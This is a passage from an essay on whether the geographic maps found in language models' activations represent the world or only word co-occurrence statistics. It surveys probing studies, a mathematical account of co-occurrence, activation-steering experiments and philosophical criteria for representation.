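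No real landscape shaped these novels, so the counts must reflect the layout that Tolkien had in mind. Counts from newspapers probably reflect what their writers had in mind too. Louwerse and Zwaan argue that speakers' knowledge of which places are close together affects which places they mention together, and that this leaves a pattern in the text. For real cities, that knowledge depends on where the cities are, because people travel, trade and look at maps, whereas Tolkien invented the layout of Middle-earth. The counts look alike in both cases, so a good reconstruction is evidence that the writers had a consistent layout in mind, but it can't show that the layout exists.

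### Directions, and people's mistakes

A map made by multidimensional scaling has no north. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, looked for one in static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for words, computed from co-occurrence statistics and unaffected by the sentence a word stands in. They used embeddings for eight European languages and the names of 25 European capitals. They defined a capital's linguistic latitude as

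similarity of its name to "North" − similarity of its name to "South",

and its linguistic longitude in the same way with "East" and "West". True latitude accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10 per cent of the variation in linguistic longitude. So the text contains a faint compass as well as a layout.

Gatti and colleagues then asked whether people's judgements share the distortions in the text. They showed 43 Italian students the names of two Italian cities and asked which was further north. The difference in true latitude better predicted whether students answered correctly, while the difference in linguistic latitude better predicted how quickly they gave correct answers. In another experiment, 41 students saw a dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The pattern was the same, though in this experiment each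 kind of latitude and longitude explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation.

Gatti and colleagues conclude from this that language accounts for the distortions in people's mental maps. That conclusion is based on response times. But real geography predicted the students' mistakes better than word statistics did, which suggests that the students had learned where Italian cities are from more than text. A language model trained only on text has no other source, so its map should follow the text's distortions more closely than a person's does.

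### From counts to coordinates

Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why compressing a table of word counts can recover a map. Their explanation covers word2vec and similar models, which learn static embeddings only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

They start by normalising the counts, because a famous city occurs near almost every word more often than an obscure one does. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal Pᵢ × Pⱼ. The entry for the pair in the normalised co-occurrence matrix is

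Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Suppose two town names would appear together by chance once in a million stretches of text, but they appear together three times. Then M is (3 − 1) / ½(3 + 1), or 1. M is 0 for unrelated words and −2 for words that never appear together.

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one for each word, that all scale by the same factor when the matrix multiplies the list. That factor is the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues capture the strongest patterns in the matrix. Karkada and others showed in earlier work that word-embedding models learn exactly these patterns as coordinates. A word's coordinate on each pattern is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the size of the eigenvalue. A model with 300 numbers per word keeps only the 300 strongest patterns.

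Geography comes in with an assumption. For place names, Karkada and colleagues suppose that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × C(distance between i and j),

where C is some function of distance alone. Two towns 100 kilometres apart then occur together equally often, relative to chance, wherever they are. The technical name for this is translation symmetry, because shifting all the towns by the same amount would leave the matrix as it was.

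Karkada and colleagues also describe how such a pattern could arise. If every passage is about some place, and each word is more likely to occur in passages about places near its own, then across all passages two words occur together more often the closer their places are. They work this out for the time of year, with "ski" more common in passages about winter and "beach" in passages about summer, and suggest that a similar argument holds for geography.

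If the towns are evenly spaced, the patterns are waves. The strongest is the slowest wave, which is low towards one end of the region and high towards the other. Weaker patterns rise and fall more often. A linear probe can use a weighted sum of these waves to approximate a west-to-east coordinate, which is a straight line. The coarse layout needs only a few patterns because the slowest waves contain most of it, but fine detail needs many more. In the idealised case, halving the probe's squared error takes about twice as many patterns along a line and about four times as many on a two-dimensional map.

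### Three towns on a road

An example with three towns shows the whole calculation. Towns A, B and C lie along a road at positions −1, 0 and 1, and their normalised co-occurrence is exp(−distance). That is 0.37 for towns one unit apart, 0.14 for towns two units apart, and 1 for a town with itself:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 |

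Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 0, −1) gives:

- for A, 1 × 1 + 0.37 × 0 + 0.14 × (−1) = 0.86
- for B, 0.37 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.37 × (−1) = 0
- for C, 0.14 × 1 + 0.37 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −0.86

The result is about 0.86 times the original list, so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Its entries put the towns in their correct order, with B halfway between the other two.

The strongest pattern in the raw matrix is (1, 1.24, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1.59. It mostly reflects that all three towns occur together more often than they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues remove what the towns have in common by subtracting the average of their embeddings. The strongest pattern is then (1, 0, −1), whose eigenvalue remains 0.86, and the only other pattern, (1, −2, 1), has an eigenvalue of 0.55.

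The towns' coordinates on the leading pattern, scaled as the theory requires, are 0.66, 0 and −0.66. A probe that multiplies them by −1.52 recovers the positions −1, 0 and 1. The sign of the coordinates is arbitrary because (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) are equally good eigenvectors. The counts determine the order of the towns but not which end of the road is west, so the probe must supply both the direction and the scale.

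The towns' positions affect this calculation only through the nine numbers in the matrix. Suppose B and C trade places. In the text-follows case, the entry for A and B becomes 0.14 and the entry for A and C becomes 0.37. The leading eigenvector becomes (1, −1, 0), which correctly puts C in the middle. In the text-fixed case, the matrix and its leading eigenvector stay the same, so the eigenvector still puts B in the middle, although C is now there.

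Real towns are not evenly spaced. If C moves from position 1 to position 2 and the text changes to match, the leading pattern, after subtracting the average, becomes (1, 0.63, −1.63). The order is still right, but the gap between B and C is six times the gap between A and B, when on the road it is only twice as large. A probe can correct this only if it also uses the weaker pattern. An embedding that kept only its strongest patterns could therefore separate clusters of towns well but order the towns inside each cluster badly. Llama-2's map has a similar weakness within countries, though this example of three invented towns doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

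### Where the theory fits and where it may not

Karkada and colleagues tested the geographical part of the theory on the 48 contiguous American states. Because the states aren't evenly spaced, the researchers filled in the matrix from the distances between the states' centres and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings trained on real text, embeddings of whole texts, and the activations of a large language model.

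That agreement is encouraging, but the proofs cover only word-embedding models. A language model also adjusts a word's activation to its context, as Karkada and colleagues point out. For example, it can use the rest of the sentence to tell the month of May from the verb "may", and the theory doesn't describe how it does this.

The assumption that only distance matters is also more plausible for American states than for the whole world, because the states share a main language, a currency and a national government. The names of two towns 20 kilometres apart, but on opposite sides of an international border, may appear alongside very different words. If borders matter that much, the matrix will have blocks of high numbers for pairs within a country, and its leading patterns will separate countries instead of varying smoothly with distance.

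It is also unclear how much the pattern depends on place names occurring together. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) controlled co-occurrence experimentally and found that traditional models of this kind reproduce maps only if the city names themselves occur together. But Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle of the months even after removing every co-occurrence of two months from their counts. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season. Many words also vary with region, so their explanation suggests that a map recovered from ordinary text would likewise survive the removal of co-occurrences between place names.

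### Static vectors against Llama-2

None of this shows how much of a large language model's map such statistics could supply. To find out, Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's world experiment, replacing Llama-2's activations with static embeddings from three widely used collections, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The places, the split into fitting and test sets, and the type of probe were the same. For a name of several words, Barenholtz usually averaged the words' vectors (their lists of numbers). No network processed the name, and word order made no difference.

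These averages gave an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with the published 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Fixed word vectors can therefore predict about half the variation in position. But Garg's probe scored 0.61 on the same set using spelling alone, so these results aren't yet strong evidence about how people write about places.

Barenholtz's other comparison avoids this problem. Wikipedia2Vec, a different collection, has a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. It computes an article's vector from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The Athens in Georgia and the one in Greece therefore have separate vectors, and the spelling of the name plays no direct part. These entity vectors cover 89 per cent of the places. On the test places they cover, the results were:

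| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
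| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

The entity vectors match the R² of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, and reach almost nine-tenths of Llama-2's score. Much of the language models' apparent advantage over word statistics therefore comes from working out which place a name refers to, information the entity vectors are given from the start.

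Word statistics appear to supply much less of the map when judged by median error. The entity vectors' median error is 2,448 kilometres, more than three times Llama-2's and twice Pythia's, although their R² is about the same as Pythia's. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia's predictions are usually closer, but some must be very far off. Whether word statistics supply nearly all of the map or only a blurred version of it depends on the measure, and the median error seems more relevant for finding a city.

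Llama-2's input vectors predict location no better than static word vectors do. Averaging the vectors for a name's fragments, before any layer has processed them, gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The rise to 0.88 happens inside the network. The greater length of Llama-2's activations doesn't explain the rise, because the score hardly fell when Barenholtz compressed them to 300 numbers, the same length as the static vectors.

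Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose similarity to place names varies with position, to see what a probe on static vectors might be picking up. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". Similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Because Barenholtz selected the most extreme words from a vocabulary of about 16,000, the list illustrates the pattern but doesn't test it.

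### Countries, towns and continents

A predictor given only each place's country gets a higher R² than Llama-2, so Barenholtz examined where Llama-2's extra accuracy over GloVe comes from. Within continents, Llama-2 ordered places by latitude far better than GloVe did, with a correlation of 0.80 against 0.33, but giving every place its country's average latitude would produce 0.92. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences Llama-2's probe predicts between places in the same country are so unreliable that discarding them improves the score.

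Barenholtz takes this as a sign that the advantage comes mostly from better sorting of places, which richer word associations could also provide. Places in a country share its language, currency and institutions, so the words around a place's name indicate its country much more readily than its position within that country.

Some evidence suggests that Llama-2's activations also hold geography that static word vectors lack. After Barenholtz removed country membership, correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 remained within countries. These fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict, so averaged word vectors don't account for most of the ordering within countries.

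Probes fitted to the static representations, like those fitted to Llama-2, failed to place a continent left out of the fitting. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees for Llama-2 and 142 for GloVe, compared with 8 and 34 when Barenholtz left out places at random. The other continents lie almost entirely to the east of the Americas, so the probe had to extend its rule far beyond the longitudes it was fitted on. If the activations contained a single coordinate system that a linear rule could convert into latitude and longitude, the extension should have worked. The result is evidence against such a system, but it doesn't favour word statistics over the language model, because both failed.

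Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, but doesn't conclude that language models have no model of the world. The largest model tested has 7 billion weights, and larger models might do more than sort by country. The entity vectors come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places, and they have an unfair advantage because they specify which place is meant. Places with an entity vector are easier for all the methods. Llama-2's R² is about 0.9 on those places and about 0.7 on the rest. The comparison is also unfair to word statistics, because averaging discards word order and mixes all the uses of a word. Barenholtz therefore treats the static scores as a minimum for what word associations can support.

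### Does the advantage grow with size?

In an earlier comparison, from 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard reported that the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only a few hundred cities and small models. Barenholtz's figures support the objection, because Pythia and Llama-2 clearly beat averaged word vectors on the larger set of places. The older finding now holds only for static vectors that already identify the place, which tie with a model of Pythia's size on R².

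Larger models do better, but with diminishing returns. The share of variation left unexplained fell from 0.119 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to 0.089 for the 70-billion one, a reduction of a quarter for ten times as many weights. It fell by roughly half from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-2-7B, but those two models also differ in training text and design, and Barenholtz's comparison can't separate these causes. The R² scores also don't show whether the 70-billion model orders towns better or only puts more of them in the right country. A country-only predictor scores 0.96, so a model could improve from 0.88 to 0.96 without learning anything about where in France a town is.

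### "Just correlations in word space"

These results can seem to support Marcus's complaint that language models have "just correlations in word space". Word statistics alone produce a recognisable map, and Karkada and colleagues can derive the layout from a table of co-occurrences.

The usual reply is that a text-only model can learn where places are only through word statistics that track geography. Finding that its map comes from correlations between words therefore explains how the cities' locations affect the activations, but doesn't show that the map represents something other than the cities. In the three-town example, it would be odd to say that the eigenvector reflects the matrix *instead of* the road, since the matrix has those numbers because of the road.

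Marcus's phrase, taken as a claim about where the map comes from, is true of any text-only model, even one with a perfect map, so it can't show that this map is defective. It has more force as a claim about what the model has learned. A model might have learned little more than associations that sort places by country, or it might have learned a layout from which one could work out the relative positions of any two places. Barenholtz's results fall between these but are closer to the first. Most of the score comes from sorting, and the failure on unseen continents is evidence against a single global layout. However, some ordering survives within countries, which sorting by country alone would not produce.

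The results also affect Fodor's reply that a thought can't be about its nearby causes when these form an endless list. That reply seems weaker for language models if co-occurrence alone accounts for most of the map, as it does by R². But co-occurrence includes many different patterns, even though one table can hold them all. For the 25,000 words in one of Karkada and colleagues' analyses, the table has more than 300 million different pairs, and British spellings, tropical diseases and Californian universities can all affect where a town appears on the map. The common feature of these patterns is that they vary with position on the Earth, which is easier to describe by mentioning places than words.

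## Whether the model uses the match with the world or the match with the text

Word statistics vary with where places are, so activations arranged to match the statistics will also roughly match geography. Williams therefore warns that the match with geography could be a coincidence or a side effect. It would be a side effect if the model relies on a match between its activations and word statistics, and the activations match geography only because the statistics do. The side-effect explanation is the most precise version of the claim that the internal map represents text, and it doesn't require imagining that cities have moved.

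A structural match can easily be a coincidence. If four coins on a table are paired with four cities, then for any relation among the cities, one can pick out pairs of coins that mirror it, but this doesn't make the coins a map. Most philosophers who explain representation by structural correspondence therefore add that the system must use, or exploit, the correspondence. A system exploits a correspondence when its processing relies on the correspondence and the correspondence explains why the system succeeds at its task.

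The best-known example is the rat's place cells, neurons that are each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. According to several models of how rats plan, the brain finds the shortest route to a goal by running through these links while the rat isn't moving. If so, the rat reaches its food partly because the links among the cells match the distances on the ground.

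### Whether later processing responds to the arrangement

Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation, splits exploitation into two conditions. One is causal sensitivity, which means the internal structure must affect later processing. Shea's example of a structure that fails this condition is the colour of neurons. If neurons differed slightly in hue, someone could match them to things in the environment so that the differences mirrored some relation among those things. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so it's implausible that the hues represent anything.

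The condition concerns the relations between activations, not just the effect of each activation by itself. A hotel's key rack may mirror the building, with one row of hooks for each floor. A clerk who finds every key by its label would do just as well if someone shuffled the keys, so the clerk uses the keys but not the layout. Similarly, a model could name Madrid's country from Madrid's activation alone, without using its distance from Lisbon's activation.

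Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that current language models have a component that can use such relations. Their attention heads compute how closely the activations of different words in the input align. An older kind of network, which compresses all the input so far into one list of numbers, has no operation for comparing the activations of different words. A current model could therefore use distances between cities, but this doesn't show that any attention head does so.

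Williams's main evidence comes from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capitals. When a model names the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a list of numbers to the activation, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same list while the model processed other prompts, and it led to "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it only moved the right capital up the model's list of candidates. Still, the same addition works for many countries, so later processing seems to respond to a relation between activations that links countries to capitals. Williams points out that sensitivity to this relation doesn't establish sensitivity to others, such as distance.

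### What counts as success

The other condition, success relevance, is that the system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the outside one. Suppose the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Processing in the frog's brain may even respond to the distances between those patterns. But the asteroids don't affect whether the frog eats, so this match can't explain why it succeeds.

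To apply the condition, we must know the system's task, because an outdated answer about a country's capital can still correctly predict what people write. Shea identifies the task from the system's history. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually food. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails when it snaps at a pellet. Both natural selection and learning from feedback can preserve a habit in this way.

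For a language model, the history is its training. Since next-word training doesn't favour true text over false, Williams concludes that a model trained only this way has the task of producing probable text. Human ratings can favour true answers, so a chatbot trained on them can acquire tasks that require true answers.

A model trained only on text could have a map of the world rather than of text, and use that map to predict text. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for the words of someone who is bad at geography. A model might use a match with the world by starting from the real capital and then adjusting its answer to a likely mistake. Another model with the same task might go straight from word patterns to the same mistake.

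Some philosophers reject the emphasis on success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a person who follows a map of Toronto with the compass reversed and gets lost every time, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, whether it succeeds or fails. That seems right for street maps, but a cartographer made the map to represent Toronto before anyone misused it. Nobody made a model's activations to represent a particular thing, so without success it is harder to say which of the many things they match they are about. Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text. Artiga (2026) is more sceptical and doubts that structural representation, on any interpretation, can serve the theoretical purposes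 recent writers have for it.

### Pulling the two matches apart

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which match a model uses. Researchers would alter the activations at some layer so that their arrangement fits the real-world structure more closely, and separately alter them to fit the word statistics more closely. The change that improves the model's success more would suggest which match the layer relies on, and loosening that match should also do more harm. Success means giving higher probability to what people write for a model trained only on text, but giving more true answers for a chatbot trained on ratings, so the experiment could give different results for the two kinds of model.

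The test works only where the structure of the world differs from that of the text, since otherwise researchers couldn't make the activations match one more closely without doing the same for the other. Williams suggests using countries whose most prominent city isn't the capital. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". If the activations matched the facts about capitals, the step that leads from France to Paris would lead from Australia to Canberra, whereas it would lead to Sydney if they matched co-occurrence.

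This example also suggests why a model trained only on text might predict it better by matching the facts. People mostly complete "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", however often they mention Australia and Sydney together. Matching simple co-occurrence more closely could therefore make the model worse at predicting text. A sceptic could reply that the relevant statistics are the ones for what follows "the capital of", but those agree with the facts in almost every case, so the two structures would no longer differ enough for the test to work. The result depends on which word statistics the researchers compare with the world, so they need to justify that choice.

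A case with invented numbers shows another difficulty. Town B is 20 kilometres from town A, across a national border, and 200 kilometres from town C in its own country. People mention B much more often with C than with A. Pushing B's activation towards A's improves the match with distances on the ground, while pushing it towards C's improves the match with word statistics. Suppose the model gives the correct next word these average probabilities:

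| Sentences about B | Activation unchanged | Pushed towards A | Pushed towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving times | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Taxes and schools | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, the averages are 0.45, 0.46 and 0.44, and the match with distance comes out ahead. If sentences about taxes and schools are three times as common, the averages are 0.475, 0.45 and 0.495, and the match with word statistics comes out ahead. An overall score would hide that the model relies on different matches for different sentences. The second result also would not clearly favour text over the world, because B and C do share a tax system, and the political map is a third structure that is as much a part of the world as distance is.

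### Pushing city names around inside GPT-Neo

The experiment closest to Williams's proposal is in *More than Correlation*. Chen and colleagues studied DeBERTa-v2 and the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo, using cities from 100 countries and adding the province or state to each name to avoid ambiguity. They fitted probes to predict each city's coordinates from the activations. They then used the probes to find small changes to an activation that would bring the predicted position closer to the true one, and applied these changes repeatedly. Changing the activation in the opposite direction moved the predicted position further from the true one.

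They first measured the effect on a classifier that they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. With GPT-Neo, moving the earlier activations towards the true positions made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes made no difference. When they pushed Tokyo's activation towards the position of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. The classifier isn't part of GPT-Neo, so although these results show that the altered position affects the last layer in a way the classifier can use, they don't show that GPT-Neo uses it.

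A second experiment measured GPT-Neo's own predictions. The researchers altered the activation at the last fragment of the city's name, in the twelfth layer, and let the model complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. After 80 steps, the share of cities for which it gave the right country had changed as follows:

| Direction of the change | Right country ranked first | Right country in the top five |
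|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.0018 | +0.0035 |
| Away from the true position | −0.4959 | −0.6984 |

The gains were less than half a percentage point, but they held up when the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. The losses took both measures almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so more accurate positions could add little. This explanation doesn't fit the results well, because if a drop of 0.4959 took the model almost to zero, it had been getting only about half the countries right. If it used positions to name countries, more accurate positions should have corrected more of its mistakes, unless most of those mistakes had some other cause.

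The losses may also occur because eighty steps in the wrong direction leave an activation unlike anything the model normally computes. That could ruin the model's answers whether or not it uses geography. Random changes of the same size would have been a natural check, but the researchers report random changes only for the classifier.

Williams has two other reservations. Neither model was trained on human ratings, so on Williams's account the researchers should have scored answers by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true. This may not matter much in practice, since people usually name the right country when they write such sentences. The more serious reservation is that Chen and colleagues altered only the match with geography. Pushing Tokyo's activation away from Japan probably also pushes it away from whatever is associated with Japan in text, so a model that relied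 entirely on word statistics could produce the same losses. The experiment is some evidence of causal sensitivity but very little evidence of which match the model uses.

### Steering along a curve

Several studies from 2026 deal better with the problem of damaged activations. Steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output, usually moves an activation in a straight line. If the activations that a model normally computes lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points the model never normally reaches, much as a straight line from Lisbon to Tokyo passes through the inside of the Earth.

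Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop for days and months and an open line for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities. Then they checked whether distances between answers inside the model matched distances in its outputs:

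| Task | Correlation using distance along the curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When the researchers moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to words that weren't days. On average across the four tasks, straight-line steering took the outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as steering along the curve did. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the paths they found followed the original curve more closely than straight lines did.

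*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that steering in a straight line tends to push a model's predictions away from the intended ones, and that steering along the curve keeps them closer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) builds on Wurgaft and colleagues' method by learning the curved surface from the data without labels.

This is much better evidence of causal sensitivity than the GPT-Neo experiment, because the arrangement of the activations predicts in detail how the outputs change. But Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test any real geography, and the days of the week come in the same order in text as in the calendar, so their results don't separate the match with the world from the match with the text.

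Another of their experiments shows that a model can use an internal map that matches nothing outside the text, so use alone can't show whether a map represents the world. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid, took a random walk across it, and gave the model the resulting list of words. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering across the sheet in one direction changed the predicted row while the column stayed the same, and steering in the other direction did the reverse. The model was clearly using this map, but apart from the researchers' own records, the grid existed only as a pattern in the prompt.

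A geographical version could steer the model from Lisbon to Warsaw and check whether it names Spain, France and Germany along the way. To help answer Williams's question, it would also need routes on which neighbouring towns rarely appear in the same kinds of text, so that following the geography and following the word statistics would give different answers.

### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding published a related proposal in 2023. It concerned linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence, but it extends naturally to places. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

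- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ordinary probing provides evidence only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represented the word.

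Harding's criterion of use requires the model to use information, whereas Williams's requires it to use a structural match. Harding also lets the researcher stipulate the model's task, while Williams derives it from training. If Chen and colleagues may stipulate that GPT-Neo's task is to name the right country, then they were correct to score it against the truth, and Williams's first reservation no longer applies. But the same activations could then represent places relative to one stipulated task and patterns of words relative to another, so the researcher's choice of task would partly decide whether the model's map represents the world or only the text.

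Yetman objects that criteria tied to particular tasks make claims about representation less general. Yetman would also drop the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. But the possibility of error is worth keeping as a criterion for a map of cities, because a map of places and a map of how people write would be wrong in different cases.

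### A definition of a world model

Machine-learning researchers have approached the same problem from the other side, by asking what it would take for a network to contain a model of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that one can write as a single equation:

φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

W is the world, and α is whatever process turns it into data, such as people writing about places. The function f₁ is the network's processing up to some layer, and g is a probe. On the left, φ is a simplified description of the world, such as a list of cities with their coordinates. The equation requires the coordinates that the probe reads from the network to agree, at least approximately, with those taken directly from the world. Both φ and g must be simple, because a complicated probe could compute the answer itself.

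Since trivial cases can satisfy the equation, Li and colleagues define three further properties:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can get the same description directly from the input data.
- It is emergent if no simple function can get it from the network's output, so that the task didn't more or less force the network to have it.
- It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way.

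Their example of a causal world model is a single neuron in a network trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation reflected whether a review was positive or negative. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the activation at different values.

Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's map is learned, because co-occurrence data already contain a rough linear model of geography. Barenholtz later did some of that work, finding that Llama-2's activations predict positions much better than its input vectors do. But whether a map is learned in this sense depends on what the network adds to its input, not on what the map represents. A network that received cities' coordinates and passed them on unchanged would not have learned a world model in this sense, but its activations might still represent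 where the cities are.

The causal property is close to Williams's causal sensitivity, but the definition includes nothing like success relevance. A map could therefore be learned, emergent and causal even if the model relied on the map's match with word statistics and the match with geography were a side effect. Li and colleagues also allow for local world models, which hold only for some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems have only these. A language model with local world models might use distances for sentences about driving and national borders for sentences about taxes.

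### Changing the state and changing the world

Researchers call steering experiments counterfactual, and philosophers use the same word for premise 4, but in different senses. Chen and colleagues asked what GPT-Neo would have written if its activation for Tokyo had been different, while premise 4 is about whether the activation would have been different if the city had been somewhere else. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes between how the input produces an internal representation and how the model uses that representation to produce its output.

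Premise 4 concerns the causal chain from the cities to the activations, whereas steering tests only the link from the activations to the output. Either kind of dependence can exist without the other. The width of a tree ring depends on rainfall even if nothing ever responds to that width. If a heating system took its reading from the thermometer with 20 degrees painted on it, repainting the thermometer at 10 degrees would turn the heating on, but no change in the room's temperature would. So even a perfect steering experiment on Madrid's activation would not show whether the activation depends on where Madrid is, and the thought experiment about moving Madrid does not show whether the model uses the activation.

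Success relevance concerns a match between an internal state and something outside the model. One can weaken this match by changing the activations, as Williams proposes, or by moving the cities. Moving the cities gives someone who thinks the map represents text a better argument than the one from premise 4. If the cities move and the text stays the same, the map no longer matches the cities' real locations, but a model trained only on text predicts that text exactly as well as before. They can therefore argue that the model's success never depended on the map matching the world.

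The weakness of this argument is that it holds the standard of success fixed along with the text. Suppose someone rebuilt a rat's maze overnight but put food wherever the rat's old map led it. The rat would find as much food as before, but the match between its map and the original maze could still have helped it earlier, when the location of the food depended on the maze. Similarly, what people write about Madrid ordinarily depends on where Madrid is, so a model could predict their words successfully by having a map that matches the actual geography.

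The defender could answer that the rat's task was always to reach a place, whereas the model's task was only to predict words. That is a fair difference, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot trained by people who rewarded true answers. If the cities moved, such a chatbot would start giving false directions to Madrid and so fail by the standard of its own training.

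## Experiments that change the text or the world described

Researchers do not need to run the text-fixed case, because its outcome is certain, but they can run similar cases. They can alter text about real things while the world stays the same. They can also invent a world, generate text from it and check whether a model's map matches that world, which is a small-scale version of the text-follows case.

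### Removing every sentence that names two months

The simplest change is to delete text. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their matrix for 25,000 words, which is roughly equivalent to deleting every sentence that names two months. They then compressed the matrix to 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle (leaving out the ambiguous "May"), and the compressed vectors nearly restored the removed co-occurrences.

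Other seasonal words hold the circle together. "December" and "January" both occur near "ski", for example, so they get similar vectors. The same can happen with towns. Suppose towns A, B and C lie in that order from south to north, and no text mentions any two of them together. With invented numbers, their normalised co-occurrence with three other words is:

| | olive | barley | fjord |
|---|---|---|---|
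| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying two towns' rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for comparing them. A and B score 0.84, as do B and C, but A and C score only 0.36. B therefore belongs between A and C, although the table has no entry for any pair of towns.

The result depends on compression. Vectors with 25,000 numbers per word could reproduce the altered matrix exactly, including the missing entries, but vectors with only 1,000 keep the broad patterns and lose isolated exceptions. Each month is missing only its entries with the 11 other months, and the researchers removed just 66 pairs out of more than 300 million. In a simplified model, they prove that the effect of such a removal vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows without limit. The words do have to be seasonal, since a handful of strongly seasonal words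 was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

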